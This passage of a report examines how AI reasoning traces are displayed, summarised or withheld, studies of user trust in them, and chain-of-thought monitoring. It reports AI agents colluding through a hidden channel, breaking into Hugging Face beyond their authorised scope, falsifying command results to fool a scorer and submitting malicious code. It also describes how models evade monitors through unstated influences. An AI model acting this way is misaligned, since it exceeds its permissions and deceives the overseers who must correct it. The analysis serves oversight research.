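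The argument is a plausible account of incentives, but each of its steps can fail. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and said it had not trained them to match Claude's usual personality, so a provider can show traces without polishing them. Hiding traces does not always prevent grading either. OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding the raw traces of the models whose reasoning they accidentally graded. The cause was faulty or badly understood training software, not a wish to please readers.

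Companies also have an internal incentive to penalise reasoning traces. If a monitor keeps finding plans to cheat, the quickest way to lower the count is to reward the model for writing fewer such plans. Hiding the traces arguably makes this more tempting, because no outsider would notice the change.

The main drawback of this arrangement is that customers who see only summaries have to take the provider's word that it left the traces alone. The accidental grading at OpenAI came to light because the company looked for it and published its findings. An outside reader of GPT-5.4's summaries could not have discovered it. Davies and Bearman point out that third parties can't reproduce a developer's scores for faithfulness or monitoring without the traces. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the traces and reporting faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of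 training. Access to the finished model's traces would not be enough by itself, because both an honest model and one that had learned to conceal well would produce traces without incriminating sentences. A fall in the faithfulness score over the later stages of training would be much more informative, as would records of what each grader could read.

A provider worried about embarrassing text could also filter the display. The filter would remove an offensive sentence only from a copy of the trace, so the model would not be rewarded for avoiding the sentence and monitors could still read the original. Filters make mistakes and may hide things that readers need, but the provider can recover those from the original, while it cannot recover a sentence that the model has learned not to write. This protection lasts only while the filter is kept separate from training. If engineers used the filter's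 verdicts to choose training examples, or counted each removal as a fault for the next model to correct, the filter would become another grader of the trace. The access for outsiders that Davies and Bearman propose could include a check that the filter and training are separate, and vetted auditors could do this without the provider publishing any traces.

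## Studies of how displayed reasoning affects users' trust

Most people who read displayed reasoning have no way to audit it, so they decide whether to believe the answer based on what they see on the screen. Several research teams have measured how the text affects that decision, often using open models so that they can show the raw trace to some participants and withhold it from others.

### Trust, reliance and telling right from wrong

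Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they trust a system. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, takes this distinction from research on how people work with machines. It adds that whether reliance is appropriate also depends on the task and the accuracy of the advice.

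Displayed reasoning can increase users' trust and reliance without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a bank's loan officer starts following the model more often, the bank gains only if the officer follows it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define false trust as the share of the answers that a user judges correct that are in fact wrong. Let $w$ be the share of all answers that are wrong, $a$ the share of right answers that the user accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

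$$\text{false trust} = \frac{w\,b}{w\,b + (1 - w)\,a}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1 - w)\,a + w\,(1 - b).$$

A user who accepts every answer has a false trust of $w$, so the measure depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. It can also be zero for a user who rejects many good answers, if the only answer they accept is right. False trust is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

### Judging answers that users cannot check

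Palod and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the displayed text from the participants' own ability to solve the problems. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow such problems but not solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 fee. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

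The team randomly divided participants into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw R1's raw trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The other two groups read explanations that DeepSeek V3 wrote from the question and answer alone. One group's explanation argued that the answer was correct, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

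| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

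(The accuracy figures don't all match the acceptance rates exactly, apparently because one of the paper's tables leaves out a participant or two.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they lead users to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Their own figures for traces suggest the opposite. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

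The answer-only group had the highest false trust of all, yet the researchers also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge the group's result and suggest that these participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. That may explain the group's poor performance, but the other groups' false trust was still lower.

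The results are also too uncertain to rank the displays. With about 200 judgments in each group, the standard error of an accuracy near 60 per cent is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The raw trace's advantage over the answer alone is 6.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 16. The true interval is probably wider, because one person's eight judgments tend to resemble each other. The raw trace's advantage over the summary, 4.2 points, is smaller than its own standard error. The experiment therefore can't tell providers whether replacing a trace with a summary makes users worse at spotting errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6.6 points, researchers would need roughly 880 judgments in each group, or 110 people judging eight answers each.

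The largest difference, the 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers, has an interval of about 2 to 27 points, without adjusting for repeated judgments or the number of comparisons. This is some evidence that traces inform readers, but it is not conclusive.

After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5 per cent of the raw traces, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written the arguments without seeing R1's reasoning. This suggests that people can't reliably tell whether a text describes what the model did by how well they feel they understand it.

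Participants accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the raw trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful. But their judgments were right more often when they found the trace unhelpful, at 66.7 per cent compared with 55.8 per cent. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace served as a warning. When participants found a summary unhelpful, 58.3 per cent of their judgments were right. The difference between unhelpful traces and unhelpful summaries may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if summarising made muddled reasoning read more smoothly.

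### When the model lacks a fact the user has

A larger experiment gives better evidence that displayed reasoning can persuade people when it shouldn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw scores for each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered most to the outcome. The AI never had that score, and the researchers told participants so. In each round, participants made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again.

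Participants saw no reasoning, a brief version with one line of reasoning leading to the recommendation, or an extensive version with three such lines.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, next 20 rounds | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy between the two (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

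Participants in every group used the extra score and became more accurate, but those who saw reasoning gained less from the score. They gave too much weight to a recommendation that they knew did not account for the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to agreement, so a short summary might persuade about as much as a longer text while giving the reader less to check. However, Chen and colleagues had tidied both the short and long versions, and every line of reasoning ended in the same recommendation, so the study does not show how people react to the false starts in a raw trace.

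*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied AI advice that was based on several types of data and was right on 75 per cent of trials. Similarly, richer displays made participants agree with the AI more often, but did not detectably improve their ability to override it when it was wrong.

These results are compatible with a benefit from traces in the exam study. A wrong exam answer usually comes from an error in the working, so a trace can contain signs of it. In the hiring task, the AI lacked a fact, so its reasoning could not reveal what that fact implied. The loan officer faces a similar difficulty if the trace never mentions the manager's note.

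### Omissions that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether readers notice missing reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one moral scenario, made up of an image and a short text, together with a model's reasoning and verdict. The researchers started from reasoning they had checked for errors, then left out an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

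| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the flaw and relied heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who reported no error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust.

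Even the 39.4 per cent figure probably overstates how many participants noticed the missing step, because participants also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the unaltered examples. If people who hadn't noticed the missing step reported errors at that same rate, only about 28 per cent noticed it, compared with 63 per cent for contradictions. On the other hand, some participants may have noticed the missing step without reporting an error, because a gap is not obviously a factual or logical error.

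Average trust was below the middle of the scale even for sound reasoning. Park and colleagues describe trust as largely unchanged by omissions, although it fell by a statistically significant 0.37 points in their model. Across all three kinds of flaw, trust averaged 1.99 among people who reported an error and 3.12 among those who missed it, close to the 3.23 for unaltered reasoning. Those who missed the flaw may have done so because they already agreed with the verdict, so this difference doesn't show that noticing a flaw causes distrust.

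Confident wording made errors harder to detect. Readers reported errors in 50.4 per cent of examples with words such as "might" and in 40.5 per cent of those with words such as "definitely", but their trust hardly differed between the two. The effect matters for summaries that turn a guess into a statement, as one of the recovered Claude summaries did.

Redaction is a form of omission, so these results suggest that many users won't notice an unmarked one. A real redaction could be even harder to spot than the gaps in this experiment, because Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, and readers could compare the reasoning with the image and the scenario. Without the sentence about the manager's note, the loan trace still contains a complete argument from overtime to approval, so nothing in it would prompt a reader to look for a missing step.

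AI models could provide a second check of the displayed text, but they too were worse at finding omissions than contradictions. Six models found 30 to 68 per cent of the omissions and 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. Asking a model specifically to look for omissions raised its detection rate to 90 per cent, but it also reported errors in half of the unaltered examples.

### What readers think a trace shows

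Even a reader who has the complete trace may misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and let the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. They then showed the trace to 80 people with university degrees and asked them which of four candidate sentences had influenced the later one.

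Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody got more than half of the 50 questions right. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. When at least half of the participants agreed on a choice, it was right only 40 per cent of the time. Individual accuracy on Qwen's traces was 20.9 per cent, worse than guessing, so readers' intuitions seem to have led them away from the right sentence.

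One problem asked how far a man called James runs in a week. Later in its reasoning, the model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that quotes this distance had no effect on that statement, although a reader would naturally trace it there. When the researchers instead removed a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, the model began to plan rather than state the distance.

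In this example, deleting the distance from the trace changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its final answer or the facts that supported it. The model could still get the distance from the question. Levy and colleagues therefore show that readers can't reconstruct how one sentence led to another, at least in these two models, but not that readers misjudge which steps drove the answer.

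Readers are also poor at recognising deliberately false explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the model to misstate its reasons in some of its explanations. When participants rated responses one at a time, trust didn't differ significantly between the false explanations and the supposedly honest ones, and average ratings were close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false explanations lower. The individual ratings are the better guide to ordinary use, because users normally see one response at a time. However, the researchers did not check that the supposedly honest explanations reflected how the model had chosen its headlines.

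A display can increase trust even if it contains no reasoning about the user's problem. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Some of them saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice appeared. The panel showed only a statement of what the chatbot aimed to do, such as rely on expert knowledge, and the chatbot's advice was generated with the same prompt for every group. On a 100-point scale for understanding and trust, people who saw the statement about expertise gave an average rating of 71.6, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no panel. One participant took the statement as confirmation that the chatbot had used reliable sources. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not differ significantly.

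Readers find more errors in reasoning when they can check each step themselves. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which contained an inserted error. Participants detected errors 73.5 per cent of the time with ordinary text and 85.6 per cent of the time with an interactive diagram of the same steps, and they worked faster with the diagram. *ReTrace* (2025) tested visual displays of reasoning traces and found that people given the raw text mostly searched it for the answer, while those given a structured display examined the whole process. Raw traces may therefore be hard to use partly because of their format, which a provider could improve without removing anything. Better formatting helps readers find mistakes in the text,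 but it can't reveal an influence on the answer that the text never mentions.

### Experts, repeated use and real stakes

The experiments that compared raw traces with summaries used members of the public, but related studies with doctors have had more encouraging results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate in their diagnoses than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's standard output, which had little or no explanation.

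Spitzer and colleagues' other results give little support to their suggestion that the explanations helped doctors to find and correct GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent with its standard output, so the doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning had better advice. In cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4 per cent) and with the standard output (30.6 per cent). As with the exam problems, the explanations did not make people noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers.

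Even trained readers can give up a correct answer when the supporting text looks convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians who used an AI system that cited medical sources. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when the AI contradicted a correct initial answer, they kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the citations themselves, differences between cases may explain part of the gap. The study also concerns citations, not reasoning.

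None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. Participants in the hiring study judged 40 candidates, but the researchers never told them which decisions were right, so they had little chance to learn when to distrust the AI. A loan officer who sees which borrowers default might learn, but slowly and only about loans the bank approved.

The stakes were also low. A wrong judgment cost participants 25 cents in the exam study and 7.5 cents in the hiring study, and the doctors' decisions affected no patients. People might read more carefully when a mistake matters, or less carefully when they have many files to get through.

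Errors are also rarer in ordinary use than in the exam study, where half of the answers were wrong. If only 5 per cent were wrong and acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be about 4.5 per cent with the answer alone and 3.7 per cent with the raw trace. But acceptance rates would probably change, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

### Notices that reasoning is missing

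A notice could make users aware that some reasoning has been omitted. Claude users in 2025 saw such a message when part of the reasoning was unavailable. No published experiment appears to have tested how a notice that reasoning has been removed or summarised affects users. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of disclosure.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how 40 readers responded to notices about the use of AI in news articles. Detailed notices lowered trust, but one-line notices didn't. Both led readers to check sources more often. If notices about redacted reasoning had the same effects, a short one might encourage users to check an answer without making them distrust the system as a whole.

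*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a more alarming disclosure, an explanation of a manipulative AI agent's tactics. Participants who saw it after dealing with the agent rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for those who didn't see it. Their intention to rely on the agent's advice fell by about 0.5 standard deviations, less than the 0.8 drop in their ratings of its good intentions. A redaction notice might likewise change what people think of a model more than what they do with its answers, so researchers should measure both.

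A suitable experiment would vary the notice and the removal separately:

| | No notice | Notice that a passage is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | Ordinary full display | Effect of the notice alone |
| Passage removed | Unmarked redaction | Marked redaction |

One group needs to see a complete trace with a false notice that part of it is missing, because people may react to the notice itself. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards. Two more groups could read the same summary, one with a label saying that another model wrote it and one without.

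Some of the removed passages should expose a wrong answer, as the sentence about the manager's note might, and others should be harmless. The researchers would record trust ratings, whether participants accepted right and wrong answers, and whether they opened the original file to check. The notice would be useful if it reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. A similar drop in both would suggest that participants had become warier in general without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

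A study would need about 390 judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in their acceptance from 54 to 44 per cent. If each person judged four wrong answers, each group would need nearly 100 people, about four times the size of the groups in the exam study. Showing that the notice reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones would take roughly twice as many.

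The experiment should also vary how often the notice appears. An identical label on every summary can't help users decide which answers to doubt, and they may stop reading it. A notice that appears only when a filter has removed something is more informative, but its value depends on whether the removed passages relate to the answer. The experiment could test whether people learn to use the notice well or ignore it by having loan officers use the system for several weeks and see how their decisions turn out.

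## What overseers lose when reasoning is edited or withheld

Some people have to read a model's reasoning as part of their job, whether to stop an agent before it does damage, defend a decision it helped to make, or establish afterwards what information it had. *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), divides this work into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents. A summary of the reasoning may be adequate for one of these tasks but useless for another.

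### Five overseers and what they can read

| Overseer | What it can usually read | What it needs the reasoning for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's automated monitor | Raw trace and actions | To decide whether to stop an agent now |
| Business customer | Answer, plus a summary on request | To check and defend a decision |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the provider agrees to share | To test the provider's safety claims |
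| Incident investigator | Whatever the company hands over | To establish what the agent knew and why it acted |
| Court or regulator | Whatever the parties produce or the law compels | To decide who is responsible |

The provider's monitor has the most complete access to an agent's reasoning. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typically another frontier model that reviews both the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them. It can therefore respond to a plan before the agent carries it out. Because the provider has the original text, its monitor doesn't have to rely on a summary, which might omit the sentence that revealed the plan.

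A business customer can run its own monitor, but with most commercial models that monitor has to work from summaries. In the invented loan case, if the summary dropped the manager's note and the bank's internal auditors asked why the loan was approved, the bank might sincerely tell them that overtime explained the decision.

Outside evaluators need the raw reasoning text to reproduce a developer's scores, and Davies and Bearman give another reason to share it. If a developer moved to a design that reasons in numbers instead of words, the clearest sign to outsiders would be that traces disappeared from the interface that approved outsiders use. An evaluator who received only summaries might not notice the change, because a summariser can write a fluent paragraph from a trace with little content.

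The order of events matters to an investigator as much as the content. In the loan trace, the model mentions the note before it counts the overtime. A summary that reverses this order loses the hint that the note prompted the model to look for a better figure. The summary is also a problem for a court because it comes from a model run by a company whose conduct may be in dispute.

### How much the reasoning adds to detection

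OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) tested monitors in three ways, according to Duzan and Cooper Stickland's *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026). In the first, researchers changed the prompt, and the monitor had to infer from the trace whether the change influenced the model. In the second, the monitor looked for the steps the solution required. In the third, it judged whether the output had a measurable property, such as reward hacking.

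The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of true cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}.$$

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Overall scores were between about 0.7 and 0.8, roughly what a monitor would get if it caught 87 per cent of true cases and cleared 87 per cent of innocent ones. OpenAI also found that monitors with the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, as Baker and colleagues had found earlier for reward hacking. Monitoring actions alone may also be becoming less effective. 凤凰网 reported that in the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 tests, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier models did.

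Duzan and Cooper Stickland suspected that such scores depend on how researchers produce the behaviour. In most tests of monitors, researchers instruct the model to hide something or give it a reason to. Duzan and Cooper Stickland instead wrote pairs of prompts containing the same irrelevant detail, once as a casual aside and once with an instruction to act on it and hide having done so. They ran the prompts on seven reasoning models and, when the detail changed a model's behaviour, recorded how often a monitor based on GPT-5 detected its influence.

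When the prompt contained the secret instruction, the monitor caught 60 to 94 per cent of the changes, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. When the same detail was only an aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points on two of the four tasks and by 11 on a third. On OpenAI's measure, the scores for asides were:

| Task | Example of the irrelevant detail | Score |
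|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | A remark about an airline's labour practices | 0.16 |
| Rating essays, CVs, patients or creative writing | The poet is vegan | 0.49 |
| Hard exam questions | Correct answers to the examples share a position | 0.18 |
| Writing code with a free choice of library | A concern about how a library's contributors are treated | 0.81 |

The monitor had an advantage because the researchers told it exactly which detail to look for, which an overseer in ordinary use rarely knows. The manager's note in the loan case is like one of these asides. If the manager had written "approve this and don't say I asked", a monitor would probably have had a better chance of noticing.

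Duzan and Cooper Stickland also made some asides harder to use by splitting the fact into linked parts that the model had to connect in writing. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent. This supports the argument that reasoning is easier to monitor when the model needs it, but much less strongly than METR's test with complex clues, which set a looser standard.

When the researchers added instructions like those a developer might use to reduce bias, detection on the everyday choices fell from 16 to 5 per cent, although the details still influenced the models. A bank that instructs its loan model to disregard irrelevant remarks could therefore end up with reasoning that shows less sign of bias, even though the model is just as biased as before.

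For a monitor with access to the agent's actions, the value of the reasoning is the improvement it brings over the actions alone. Davies and Bearman call this uplift. Writing $D$ for the share of harmful runs that the monitor detects,

$$\text{uplift} = D(\text{actions and reasoning}) - D(\text{actions}).$$

As an invented example, suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful runs from actions alone, 85 when it also reads the raw traces, and 70 when it reads summaries instead. Summarising would lose 15 of the 25 detections that the raw traces added. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment can't provide real figures for this loss. Their monitor read only summaries for the three Claude models and only raw traces for the other four, so any difference in detection could come from the models themselves.

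Seeing a model's reasoning should help a monitor most when the actions look ordinary, as a single loan approval does, but the monitor then has little other evidence to rely on if the reasoning is misleading. The *Science News* article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

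### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

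Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's actions and its raw chain of thought.

The reasoning was most useful for establishing motive. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat the software that would score them. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

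The traces also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one declined to take part. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

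At least 96 transcripts from the incident contained command results that agents had falsified, mostly in small and obvious tests. In the cases METR saw, the reasoning showed that the agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. Without the reasoning, an investigator who saw the falsified logs might reasonably conclude that the agents were hiding from people.

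The agents seemed uninterested in altering their own reasoning, so in this incident the reasoning was in one respect a more dependable record than the action log. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on chains of thought may have left the agents unconcerned about who read theirs. If so, avoiding such training has a practical benefit, though it may not last if future models expect investigators to read their reasoning.

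### What the investigators did not have

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction, but the record had gaps. The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample gives little evidence about agents that knew of the attack and did not take part. After METR pointed out these limits, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. METR estimates that the final collection captured a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity on the message board.

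The agreed scope ended on 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators could not resample its reasoning to test whether a stated motive had made any difference.

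Readers of the published report see even less of the reasoning than METR did. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, citing intellectual property, and METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to METR's conclusions. It also discloses that concern about whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgments during drafting and redaction.

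Even with full access, the investigators still relied on summaries because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours for one million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years. The team had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, and these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

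In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators could correct this because they had the original text. With only the summaries, they would have had two reassuring accounts that they could not check.

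Overseers who see the reasoning only after the event also cannot use it to prevent the harm. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

### Traces as evidence of intent

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce scrutiny. They start from several incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department, and Google's Gemini hacking several companies.

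Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended, so an AI agent's reasoning trace can bear on the responsibility of the people who ran it. If an agent wrote that it was leaving the systems it had permission to use, and the company's monitor could read that sentence, the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have known. The company could make that argument more easily if it had kept only a summary that described the agent as "investigating the evaluation environment".

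The obvious objection is that an unfaithful trace is poor evidence of intent. How serious this is depends on whether the trace contains an admission or omits one. Let $S$ be a written statement of a forbidden aim and $I$ the fact that the aim really guided the agent. Finding the statement changes the odds by

$$\frac{P(S \mid I)}{P(S \mid \text{not } I)}.$$

As an invented example, if agents with the aim write it down 40 per cent of the time and agents without it do so 2 per cent of the time, an admission multiplies the odds that an agent has the aim by 20. Finding no admission lowers those odds only to about 0.61 times their earlier value (0.6/0.98). An admission would then be good evidence that an agent has the aim, even though most agents with the aim don't mention it, while finding no admission would be weak evidence that an agent lacks it.

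The objection is stronger against the assumed 2 per cent. A court could mistake a dramatic line in the reasoning for a motive, such as the declarations of self-preservation that barely affected the outcome in the blackmail experiments. Supporting evidence reduces this risk. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' messages to one another and their actions fit the aims in their reasoning, so the account of their motives doesn't depend on the traces alone. A single loan decision would provide far less evidence to compare with the reasoning.

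Both uses of a reasoning trace require the original wording. For example, changing "might be outside scope" to "is outside scope" makes an agent seem to have known something that the original presents only as a possibility.

### What current rules ask for

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models that pose systemic risks. Developers that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to these models after release, including their chains of thought where available, unless a model is shown to be similarly safe to others. Signing is voluntary, and the commitment to provide access does not extend to customers or people affected by a model's decisions.

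EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. By that standard, 20,000 tokens of raw reasoning trace probably wouldn't satisfy the duty, and a clear summary would do so only if it described what had really happened rather than a post-hoc rationalisation.

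The ruling also requires a company that claims trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A provider that wants to keep raw traces confidential could likewise give them to a regulator or court, which would decide how much to disclose.

That right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, but in the loan case a human officer decides. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a broader right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part that certain high-risk systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness, played in a decision that significantly affects someone. (The EU has been revising the Act's timetable for such systems.) The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, so the bank would have to explain the model's part in its decision, while the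 provider held the reasoning text that might show it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could meet these requirements without sharing any of the model's reasoning.

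### Recommendations and what developers have done

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results when they release models, and consider them in training and deployment decisions. The Institute's *Loss of Oversight*, from May 2026, drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. The Institute has since tracked the relevant properties in its own pre-release tests of models, and Taylor and colleagues published the first results in December.

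Developers have done more to meet the request to publish than the request to standardise. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 against five indicators: outside access to traces together with details of the model's architecture, the readability of the reasoning, its faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, and uplift. At least one company had reported each indicator, but none had reported all five. Disclosure was voluntary, and without standard tests outsiders could not easily compare the figures across companies.

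Companies have published unfavourable results about how well their own models can be monitored. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. OpenAI's report of a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra drew wide criticism, including from a US senator who called for a risk assessment. OpenAI released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

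They recommend repeating their audit with deeper access, either through evaluators who work inside the companies or through an independent verification body. METR's investigation was a short example of the first arrangement, and it shows why the right to return to the records matters. After leaving OpenAI's offices, the investigators found that they had lost track of which agent wrote a passage they quoted. They remembered seeing many similar passages but had not collected them, and they could no longer search the transcripts.
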